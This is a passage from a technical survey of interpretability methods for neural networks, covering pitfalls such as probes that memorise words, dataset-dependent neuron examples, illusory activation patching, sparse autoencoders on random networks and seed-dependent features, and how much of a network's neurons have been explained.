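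Templeton and colleagues note that researchers first used sparse dictionary learning, the technique behind sparse autoencoders, to model biological neurons as the basic factors underlying natural images, whereas work on language models treats neurons as the data to explain and learned features as the factors. The new results suggest that in late MLP layers it is often more accurate to treat neurons as the factors, since a search over all directions repeatedly finds the neurons.

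That search could go back to using neurons only because every neuron is also a direction, so the survey's claim about generality still holds. The circuits illustrate it. Llama's agreement circuit has about 200 units, its addition circuit has 28 neurons, and the hand-picked Texas group has two, in different layers. These features are linear combinations in which nearly all the weights are zero, but attributing any of them to one neuron would still leave something out.

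The results weaken the inference that learned features are better in practice because they are more general. Neurons need no extra training, reproduce the layer exactly and stay the same when the analysis is repeated. There are also far fewer neurons than possible directions, so accidental matches are less likely. It makes sense to try small groups of neurons first and to turn to learned features when those fail, or when the concept is as specific as a word pair. Shabalin and Piotrowski still recommend transcoders for some purposes, provided that the transcoders have at least four times as many features as the layer has neurons.

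How neurons compare with learned features may also depend on the model's design. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated neurons let a layer hold more features while keeping few of them active, and that mixture-of-experts models do this to a greater extent. One layer of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, about half as many as a typical transcoder has features. If this explanation is right, neurons' poor reputation comes partly from older models such as GPT-2, and researchers would need to check whether it is deserved in each new design.

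## False findings when any direction may be chosen

False findings are easier to make when researchers can choose any combination of neurons. By Cover's theorem, a direction can fit its labels only by chance. Testing the direction on new texts exposes this error, but other false findings can pass the test.

### Probes that memorise words

A probe that labels each word's part of speech may be using grammatical information in the activations, or it may only have learned to recognise individual words and memorised their labels, such as "verb" for "walk". Testing it on new sentences does little to distinguish these cases, because most of their words also occurred in the training sentences.

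Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise:

1. Give every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 parts of speech. "Walk" might become a preposition, and it keeps that label in every sentence.
2. Train a second probe of the same design to predict the random labels from the same activations.
3. Compute selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

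The table shows their results for ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Without the control task, the three probes would look equally good. Even the linear probe predicted meaningless labels with about 71% accuracy on sentences that were not in its training data.

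Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because it could identify words more easily there.

A feature may be present even when a probe for it has low selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can supply the information needed for the random labels, since those labels depend on the word and the activations encode the word. The paper's own probe scored 74% on random labels, which would have made it the least selective one tested, although a different test had pointed to the opposite conclusion. Barez and colleagues interpret low selectivity more cautiously, as a sign that a researcher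 cannot tell what the probe is using.

Researchers still use control tasks, and can adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states, taken from a model's written reasoning, would work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have done well by recognising a state's position. One control therefore gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

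A cut-off on one neuron has too few settings to memorise thousands of words. But a researcher who chooses the best of many neurons can still pick one that tracks a shortcut, such as position, so controls are useful for neurons too.

### Top examples that depend on the collection

Neuron 1 in the three-neuron layer responds to texts about Dallas and to rental contracts. Its strongest examples would probably be about Texas in a collection of news articles, but would be contracts in a collection of legal documents. Two researchers using different collections could each find a clear pattern and confirm it on new texts from their own collection.

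In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found this problem in BERT, an older language model. They gave it about 625,000 sentences from four collections. The questions from the website Quora that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

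Pairs of annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set was random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. These "neurons" are entries of the vector that BERT's last layer produces, so their similarity to random directions is weak evidence about neurons in the ordinary sense.

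Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns to how BERT's vectors are arranged. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are often neighbours with a common theme. The collections also occupy different regions of the space, so the sentences furthest along the same direction are a different group of neighbours in each collection.

Some directions did have a more general meaning. The researchers sorted each collection by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily. For about 1.6% of neuron-word pairs, the trend was the same in all four collections. That share is small, but roughly 25 times what one would expect if the trends were unrelated across collections.

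To catch an interpretation that holds for only one dataset, researchers can test it on several. They now commonly test descriptions on examples that activate the neuron or direction weakly or not at all, as well as on those that activate it strongly. These tests catch a description that fits only the top examples, but if all the examples come from one dataset, they miss a description that fits only that dataset. Interpretations of single neurons and of directions are equally prone to this error.

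### Patching a pathway that the model does not use

Interventions are supposed to provide stronger evidence, because they show that changing a feature changes the model's behaviour. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one input, records some activations, and inserts them into a run on another input. To patch only along a direction v of length 1, the researcher computes

patched h = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

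where h comes from the current run and h′ from the other one.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change behaviour in the expected way even if the layer plays no part in that behaviour. Two neurons are enough to see how. Suppose neuron 1 outputs 4 for texts about Texas and 0 for all others, but no later part of the model reads it. Neuron 2 would push the model towards saying "Austin", but it outputs 0 for every text. The layer's push towards "Austin" is therefore

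0 × neuron 1 + 1 × neuron 2

A text about Dallas gives the activations (4, 0) and a text about Seattle gives (0, 0). The table shows the effect of copying different parts of the Dallas activations into the Seattle run.

| Part copied | Patched activations | Push towards "Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (4, 0) | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Both neurons | (4, 0) | 0 |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | (2, 2) | 2 |

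In the last row, the weighted sum along the direction is 4/√2 for the Dallas vector and 0 for the Seattle vector. Multiplying the difference by (1/√2, 1/√2) gives (2, 2). The direction responds to Texas because of neuron 1, which is disconnected, and affects the output because of neuron 2, which is dormant. A researcher who saw only the last row would wrongly conclude that the model gets information about Texas from this layer.

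Real MLP layers can have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with only 768 entries. The activations can therefore change along at least 2,304 dimensions without affecting the layer's output, because the neurons' contributions cancel.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in sentences like "When Mary and John met, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had found that attention modules pass on a signal about which name came first, and that one MLP layer on the signal's route contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction so that patching it makes the model act as if the names were in the other order. They measured the average fall in the model's preference for the correct name. A fall of more than 100%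 means the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct answer. In the residual stream just after that layer, removing the disconnected part, which there means the part that the three most important attention units downstream do not read, made little difference. The test sentences used new names, places and wording, so overfitting does not explain the result. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the MLP layer's weights with random numbers.

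They also found directions in the larger GPT-2 XL that could change a fact, for example by making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect again disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction. They showed that patching along one direction is closely related to ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing the output weights of one MLP layer. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the layer stored the fact. This may explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that did not seem to contain them.

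### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called these directions illusory. Some developers of distributed alignment search objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), pointing out that removing the disconnected part can make even a correct explanation look wrong.

Their example is a small network that Makelov and colleagues had used themselves. For an input x, its three hidden neurons output (x, 0, x), and the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the network returns x and the signal passes through neuron 3. If the input is 1 and a researcher patches neuron 3 from a run with input 5, the output becomes 5, as it should. Removing the disconnected part of neuron 3's direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the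 intended change, so neuron 3 would fail the test.

But that figure depends on the length of the vector. If we rescale the vector to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 and neuron 3 passes. This contradicts a footnote in which Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the failure worse. Their broader complaint still holds, because the mixed direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 now passes as well. The network has only one output, so every direction points along (0, 2, 1) once its disconnected part is removed, and the test does not separate good directions from bad ones. GPT-2's MLP layer writes to 768 entries instead of one, so it does not have this problem.

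Wu and colleagues also questioned the experiments. The MLP direction reduced the model's preference by 46.7% but changed its answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. A fall in the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50%, although the answer would stay the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often share a signal, so three components with effects of this size would be enough to change the answer. Wu and colleagues' objection is stronger for the experiments on facts, where each direction was trained and tested on the same pair. Such a direction may only produce one particular answer, and testing it on other facts would show this.

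The two groups mostly agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with names, they changed 70% of the answers by patching the residual stream and about 4% by patching the MLP layer. The groups disagree about how to interpret a direction with a large disconnected part. Wu and colleagues regard such a direction as a fact about the geometry of the network's activations, which a good method should be able to discover. Makelov and colleagues concede that an MLP layer could contain two signals that cancel each other, in which case patching one of them would reveal something true. They think this is unlikely because, by their argument, such directions should exist in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components, whatever the layer's weights.

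In the small network, patching neuron 3 alone also gives activations that no input produces, (1, 0, 5). The fact that patched activations never occur in a normal run therefore does not settle the matter.

The practical advice is less controversial. A researcher can compare the patch's effect with that of patching the whole layer, remove the disconnected part of the direction, and test on new examples. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything earlier layers pass on at that position has to go through it.

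Patching a single neuron avoids the worst of the problem, because the researcher cannot combine one neuron's activity with another neuron's influence. But it can still reveal a signal that other neurons normally cancel.

### Readable features in untrained networks

Sparse autoencoders choose directions without labels, so they cannot memorise them, but they can still find features unrelated to what the network learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights.

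A language model wrote and tested descriptions of 100 learned features from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one, so the problem was less serious there. A control in which every word received fresh random numbers as its input scored close to chance.

One possible reason is that random layers preserve structure that is already in the text. Suppose the input vector is a sum of a few features, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. A random linear layer W then produces

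Wx = (WD)z

An autoencoder can still recover z, which stays the same even though the directions have changed. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random layers with a nonlinear function may even make the structure sparser. They left open which effect matters more in transformers.

The features learned from random and trained networks did differ. Those from random networks typically responded to one word, such as "trainers" or "papers", at every depth. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, such as terms for economic development. The researchers therefore recommend comparing every result with a random network and measuring how abstract the features are. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models. Comparison with a random network is also useful for neurons, as Ye and colleagues' results for an untrained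 model show.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They first created artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%.

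They then trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B while holding parts of them at or near random values. In one version, each learned direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This autoencoder's descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder, and it did just as well on a test that edits facts about a place. However, this version was only partly random, because a similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to about 37 degrees, and the autoencoder could still learn when to activate each direction.

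Keeping the directions completely fixed reduced performance more. The variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the score for editing facts fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Accuracy at classifying texts with the single best feature stayed at about 0.70. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, a researcher can find one that correlates with a topic even if all the directions are random. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general, and suggest that new designs should clearly beat these baselines.

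### Features that change with the random seed

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders trained from different random starts, or seeds, before Shabalin and Piotrowski did the same for transcoders. Paulo and Belrose paired each feature in one run with its best match in another, and counted the two as shared if their input directions and their output directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

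| Model | Learned features | Shared by two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | about 33,000 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

With nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one run still appeared in none of the others. Larger autoencoders shared fewer features across runs, and longer training increased the overlap. Autoencoders trained with the standard sparsity penalty were more consistent from run to run than those that keep a fixed number of features active. Earlier studies of smaller autoencoders had found overlaps above 90%.

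A feature found in only one run could still be easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1, yet the closest feature in the other run was unrelated. On average, though, features that appeared in more runs had better descriptions. Paulo and Belrose concluded that researchers should treat learned features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

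In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) interpreted their results more optimistically. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with about 16,000 features, on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either in nearly all runs or in almost none. The 75% is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's figures, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and matched features only by their output directions.

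Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones did, even though the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. They chose this ratio because unstable features were active less than half as often. Descriptions of unstable features more often referred to fragments of words (39% against 11%), while those of stable features more often referred to phrases.

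Together, the unstable features covered nearly the same subspace in every run, so they were not just noise. For example, two autoencoders might describe the circle of weekdays with features that point at different places on it, and both could reconstruct the circle. But the subspace has an effective size of 450 to 500 dimensions out of 768, so knowing that an individual feature lies within it does not tell a researcher much about that feature.

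Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features from several runs and initialized a new autoencoder with the most stable ones. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as a normal one. Researchers who can train several autoencoders can use this method to avoid most features that depend on the seed.

Single neurons do not depend on a seed, so this error does not affect them.

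## How much of a network has been explained, and which parts

The published claims about neurons and directions might all be correct and still cover only the easiest parts of a network. Researchers have measured coverage by trying to describe every neuron in a model and by recording what a set of learned features leaves out. The gaps are large, and each has at least two possible causes. People may find the missing features hard to understand, or the method may be too weak to find a description that people would understand immediately.

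Trying a better method on the same network helps show whether a low score comes from the explanation method or from features that are hard to explain. If the score rises, the old method was limiting it. If people and several methods all fail to explain the same neurons, the features are more likely to be hard, although single neurons may also be the wrong units to describe.

### A description for every neuron

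In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. They scored each description by the correlation between the neuron's true activations and those GPT-4 predicted from the description.

Only 5,203 neurons (1.7%) had a description that captured more than half of the variance, which requires a correlation above about 0.71. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI considers most of those not very interesting.

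Some of this gap was due to the method. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, larger models wrote better ones than smaller models, and scores rose when GPT-4 revised its descriptions after looking for counterexamples. OpenAI suggests two reasons why no short description might fit a neuron. The neuron could respond to many distinct concepts, or to a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for.

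Even the successful explanations were less accurate than their scores implied. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) point out that each score came from only ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but is described as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the wrong description would nearly always get a perfect score.

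Huang and colleagues therefore tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 on sentences chosen to expose both kinds of mistake. The neurons were active on 64% of the words and phrases that fitted their descriptions. Only 50% of the words and phrases that activated the neurons fitted the descriptions. One "days of the week" neuron responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

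They also checked whether small groups of neurons matched a description better than a single neuron did. For each description, they took the neurons whose own descriptions were most similar to it and trained a linear probe on their activations. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1.

| Neurons in the probe | Chosen by description | Chosen at random |
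|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Combining neurons helped, as one would expect if the concepts were spread over several of them. But with 16 neurons, choosing which to combine by their descriptions was hardly better than choosing at random.

The last test checked whether the neurons had a causal effect on the model's output. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron represents years, replacing its activation with the one from a prompt about a different year should change the answer. Huang and colleagues found that such replacements had little or no effect. A neuron could still contribute to the answer if others carry the same information, but then it would be wrong to attribute the concept to that neuron alone.

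*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compares models trained from different random seeds, on the hypothesis that neurons that recur across models are likely to be interpretable. It finds that only 1–5% of neurons recur. That is similar to the 1.7% with good descriptions, but the two groups may not contain the same neurons.

### Better descriptions

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, improved the method and applied it to all 458,752 MLP neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They treated a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and highlighted the words on which the neuron was most active. A version of GPT-4o-mini trained for this task wrote 25 candidate descriptions, and they kept the one that let a specially trained copy of Llama predict the activations best.

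The choice of description can greatly change how well a neuron seems to be explained. An earlier version of the procedure produced five candidate descriptions for one neuron near the end of the model. "Specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. A researcher who had only the low-scoring description might have concluded that the neuron was hard to understand, although it responds to a simple pattern of letters.

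In most layers of the model that Choi and colleagues studied, the most common scores were near or above 0.5. Scores in the GPT-2 study were mostly near 0 and averaged 0.151. Much of the difference may come from how the descriptions were tested, since Choi and colleagues used a different model, different texts and a predictor trained for the task, and 20 of their 25 test excerpts contained strong activations. On a sample of 100 neurons, the descriptions averaged 0.61 with the trained predictor and 0.38 with an ordinary language model. Those correlations correspond to about 37% and 14% of the variance.

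One of the researchers also spent six hours describing the same 100 neurons by hand. They could revise each description after seeing its score, but still averaged only 0.55. The researcher and the program tended to do well or badly on the same neurons. This is some of the best evidence that certain neurons are harder to describe, whoever tries. It doesn't show that the features they represent are hard to describe, because the researcher and the program saw the same kind of excerpts and each wrote one short description. They would both do badly on a neuron with several simple but unrelated meanings.

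Writing more descriptions of the same kind won't close the gap, because the best score rises quickly over the first few candidates, then slows and levels off below a perfect score. Cost is no longer the main obstacle either. Choi and colleagues spent about 4.6 cents per neuron, and EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that its pipeline could describe 1.5 million learned features of GPT-2 for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

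*NeuronScope* (2026) instead allows a neuron to have several descriptions. It treats the excerpts that activate the neuron as a mixture of groups, one for each concept. It looks for a description of each group, checks it against the activations and revises it. Neuron 1 in the three-neuron layer would get one description for Texas and another for contracts. A neuron that scores badly with one description may have several meanings that are each easy to understand. Separate descriptions could matter for many neurons, since in 2020 Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

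### Early, middle and late layers

A probe that can use only a few neurons gives a more direct measure of how widely a network spreads a feature. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes for more than 100 features on seven Pythia models, allowing each probe at most k nonzero weights. With k = 1, the probe attributes the feature to a single neuron. If accuracy is poor at k = 1 but good at k = 3, the feature probably involves several neurons.

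Researchers looked in early layers for neurons that recognise word pairs such as "social security". Many single neurons almost perfectly distinguished texts containing a pair from texts containing only one of its words. On a much larger collection of text, however, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. The summed activations of three neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else. Word pairs can share neurons and rarely interfere with one another, because only one pair can end at any given word.

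In middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to have a single role, such as detecting French text, code in the programming language Go, or patent documents. These features describe a whole passage and are present alongside many others, so interference would do more harm. Setting the French neuron to zero in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, increased the prediction error on French text by 8% and barely changed it on other text. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, removing one such neuron raised the error by only 0.2%.

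There is also indirect evidence about whole layers. In toy models of superposition, large input weights combined with negative biases limit false signals. This combination was much more common in the first quarter of the Pythia models' MLP layers than in the rest, which suggests that features share neurons more in early layers. That inference relies on an idealised model of how sharing works, and the evidence doesn't show how many features there are.

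Later evidence supports the claim about early layers better than the claim about middle ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders had more neuron-like features in late layers than in early ones, which fits the idea that early layers rely more on combinations of neurons. But *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) finds neurons that respond to the surrounding context in the first layer of GPT-2 small. The difference may be partly architectural. Pythia's first MLP layer runs in parallel with attention and receives information only about the current word, so it can't contain context neurons, whereas GPT-2's first MLP layer runs after attention.

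In Llama, the average readability score falls from layer 1 to layer 11, about a third of the way through the model, and then rises. The hardest layers to describe were therefore nearer the beginning, although OpenAI had suggested that later layers might be harder to explain. Layers 14 to 18 have two clusters of scores, one high and one low, as one would expect if some neurons had dedicated roles and others were shared. The very first layers get relatively high scores despite the evidence that their neurons are shared. This may be because a neuron's strongest examples there are often a particular word or phrase, which is easy to describe even if the neuron also responds to hundreds of others.

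A feature that needs several neurons can still be easy to understand. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "living female football player". A network could represent this with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for playing football. A probe would need all three, but a person would immediately understand each one.

Some neurons may match categories that people don't use. One neuron in the largest Pythia model was active on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on past participles in certain clauses. It could have several meanings, or one meaning that no grammatical term describes. A good test score doesn't establish what a neuron represents. Another neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, yet paper titles made up less than half of the text on which it was active. Most of the rest was section titles, which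 were too rare in the test to affect the score.

Larger Pythia models used fewer neurons per feature on average. Some facts about people had a dedicated neuron only in larger models, while the number of neurons needed for parts of speech barely changed with size. Other features can split as models get larger. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, shouting and constants in computer code. A probe for capital letters would then need more neurons in the larger model, even though each neuron is more specific.

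### What a neuron does when it is weakly active

Most descriptions of neurons are based on the inputs that activate them most strongly. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect those inputs account for in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set each neuron to zero in turn and recorded the change in the classifier's accuracy and prediction error on each of 50,000 images. They then added up the sizes of these changes, starting with the images that activated the neuron most.

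| Images included | Share of effect, first layer | Share of effect, last block | Share of effect, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The top 100 images matter about 7.6 times as much as average ones, so they are a reasonable place to start. But a description that fits only those images would leave 98.5% of the neuron's measured effect unexplained. The measure may exaggerate the importance of weak activations, because it adds up the sizes of thousands of small changes, many of which don't change the classifier's answer.

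One neuron in the last block responded most strongly to snowmobiles, skis and sleds, and more weakly to dogs. Earlier methods described this neuron only in terms of snow.

Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron as a weighted list of concepts:

activation ≈ w₁ × P(concept 1) + w₂ × P(concept 2) + …

Here P is the probability that the concept is present in the image. To find the list, they do the following:

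1. Estimate P for every image and every concept, either from human labels or with SigLIP, a model that judges how well a phrase matches an image. The list for SigLIP includes about 6,800 English nouns and two sets of existing labels.
2. Fit a weight for each concept so that the sum predicts the neuron's activation on all the training images, with a penalty that keeps most weights at or near zero.
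3. Build a shorter list one concept at a time. At each step, try the ten remaining concepts with the largest weights and add the one that improves the prediction most.
4. Stop after ten concepts, or earlier if the next one adds too little, and refit the weights.

For the snow neuron, the list begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. It describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, which is the reverse of a linear probe, where a concept is described as a weighted sum of neurons. In the three-neuron layer, neuron 1 is approximately 2.5 × Texas + 3 × contracts. That formula predicts activations of 2.5, 2.5, 3 and 0 for the four texts, and the true values are 3, 2, 3 and 0. The correlation between the predicted and true values is 0.96, compared with 0.41 for the description "Texas" alone.

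In the last block of ResNet-50, the new descriptions predicted activations on unseen images with an average correlation of 0.38, twice that of the best earlier method (0.19). In four other image networks, the averages ranged from 0.22 to 0.50, again well above earlier methods. The neurons were the same and most of the added concepts were ordinary nouns, so a large part of the gap was due to the form of the description.

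A stricter test replaced each neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the classifier's prediction error. A score of 0 means the description was no better than using the neuron's average activation, and 1 means it was as good as the neuron itself. Weighted lists scored 0.07, and no earlier method scored above 0.022, so the best descriptions missed nearly all of the detail that affects the output. The missing detail could be hard to understand, or it could involve concepts that were not on the list or combinations that a simple sum cannot express. A list of ten weighted concepts is also less readable than a single phrase, and Oikarinen and Weng didn't test whether people could use such lists.

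### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Descriptions of single neurons may fail because neurons are the wrong units. Sparse autoencoders learn directions to use instead, but they don't reproduce the activations exactly. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied the part of the activations that sparse autoencoders miss in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B.

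Suppose that a model's activations are the sum of three features, for Texas, recipes and ice hockey, with directions at right angles, and that the autoencoder has learned only the first two. Its error on any text is the ice hockey part of the activations, which a fixed linear formula can extract. Engels and colleagues therefore looked for the table of weights B that best predicts the error from the activations x, and split x into three parts:

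x = autoencoder's output + Bx + remainder

They would expect the middle term, the linear error, to contain features that the autoencoder hasn't learned yet. This term made up about half of the error, though its share ranged from 15% to 72% across autoencoders.

In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the linear error shrank as the autoencoders got larger, while the remainder stayed about the same size. This is a reason to interpret the two parts differently. The linear error reflects a weakness of the method, since a larger autoencoder reduces it. It would probably also contain any feature like the hard one in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, which had a clear direction but little variance, and a larger autoencoder might eventually learn such a feature.

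The remainder is less well understood. Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The one for the remainder left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and a language model's descriptions of its features were about five percentage points less accurate. These differences are small but suggest that the remainder contains fewer ordinary features. Both parts of the error worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the remainder isn't harmless noise.

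A better procedure for choosing which learned features to activate cut the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but barely changed the remainder. Allowing more features to be active at once did reduce the remainder, so some of it comes from limiting each word to a short list of features. The two readings are hard to separate here, because a longer list describes the activations better but is harder for a person to understand.

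Small and large autoencoders also tended to reconstruct the same words badly. For most of the autoencoders tested, a linear probe on the model's activations could predict 70–95% of the variation in the size of the error. Some contexts are consistently harder for these methods, but the experiments did not test whether people would also find them harder to understand.

### A quarter of the prompts

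Researchers can also measure coverage by counting how often they can explain a model's answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this informally for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They used attribution graphs, which show the learned features that contribute to one answer and how those features affect one another. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Circuit Tracing* introduces the method, which replaces a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

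The graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which does not mean they explained a quarter of the model. They say this share is hard to quantify precisely, and it depends on which prompts they chose and what satisfied them. They published only successful examples, which they call a biased sample, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

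A graph can fail to explain part of the computation even when its features are understandable. The transcoder doesn't reproduce the model exactly, so each graph contains "error nodes" that stand for the difference and have no interpretation. The method also copies the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. Researchers then remove the less important parts of the graph and group similar features by hand, which makes the graph readable but leaves out more of the computation.

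The question about the capital of the state containing Dallas is one of the successes. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento", so it uses the state as an intermediate step. But they also found a shortcut that works alongside the two-step route, so the two-step account is correct but incomplete.

Using neurons avoids the transcoder's errors, but the circuit still has to be simplified. Arora and colleagues had to leave out most of the neurons in their trace of the same question to make the circuit readable. A more exact method can therefore give researchers more to interpret.

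A feature that researchers fail to find may not exist. Haiku can plan a rhyme before it starts a line of verse. In one poem, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the previous line, and changing them altered the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the transcoder may have missed the features, or Haiku may not have planned ahead.

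## Whether simple successes have misled the research field

Lindsey and colleagues said that they had published only their successful attribution graphs. Räuker and colleagues had warned in 2022 that publishing only successes could steer research towards methods that fail on complex subprocesses. Their warning is partly a claim about how researchers behave, so we can't settle it only by measuring networks. The argument behind it has four steps, which need different kinds of evidence.

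| Step | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Some methods can explain subprocesses that others can't | Tests of several methods on the same subprocesses |
| Some subprocesses are harder to explain than others | Subprocesses on which people and several methods all do badly |
| Papers show a method's best cases | A comparison of published cases with a random sample |
| Effort therefore goes to methods that fail on the rest | A record of what researchers worked on, and why |

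### How a showcase can pick the wrong method

Some invented numbers show how the steps fit together. Suppose that 20% of a network's subprocesses are simple, and that method A explains 90% of the simple ones and 5% of the others. Its true success rate is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22

or 22%. If its developers test it only on simple subprocesses, readers will see a rate of 90%.

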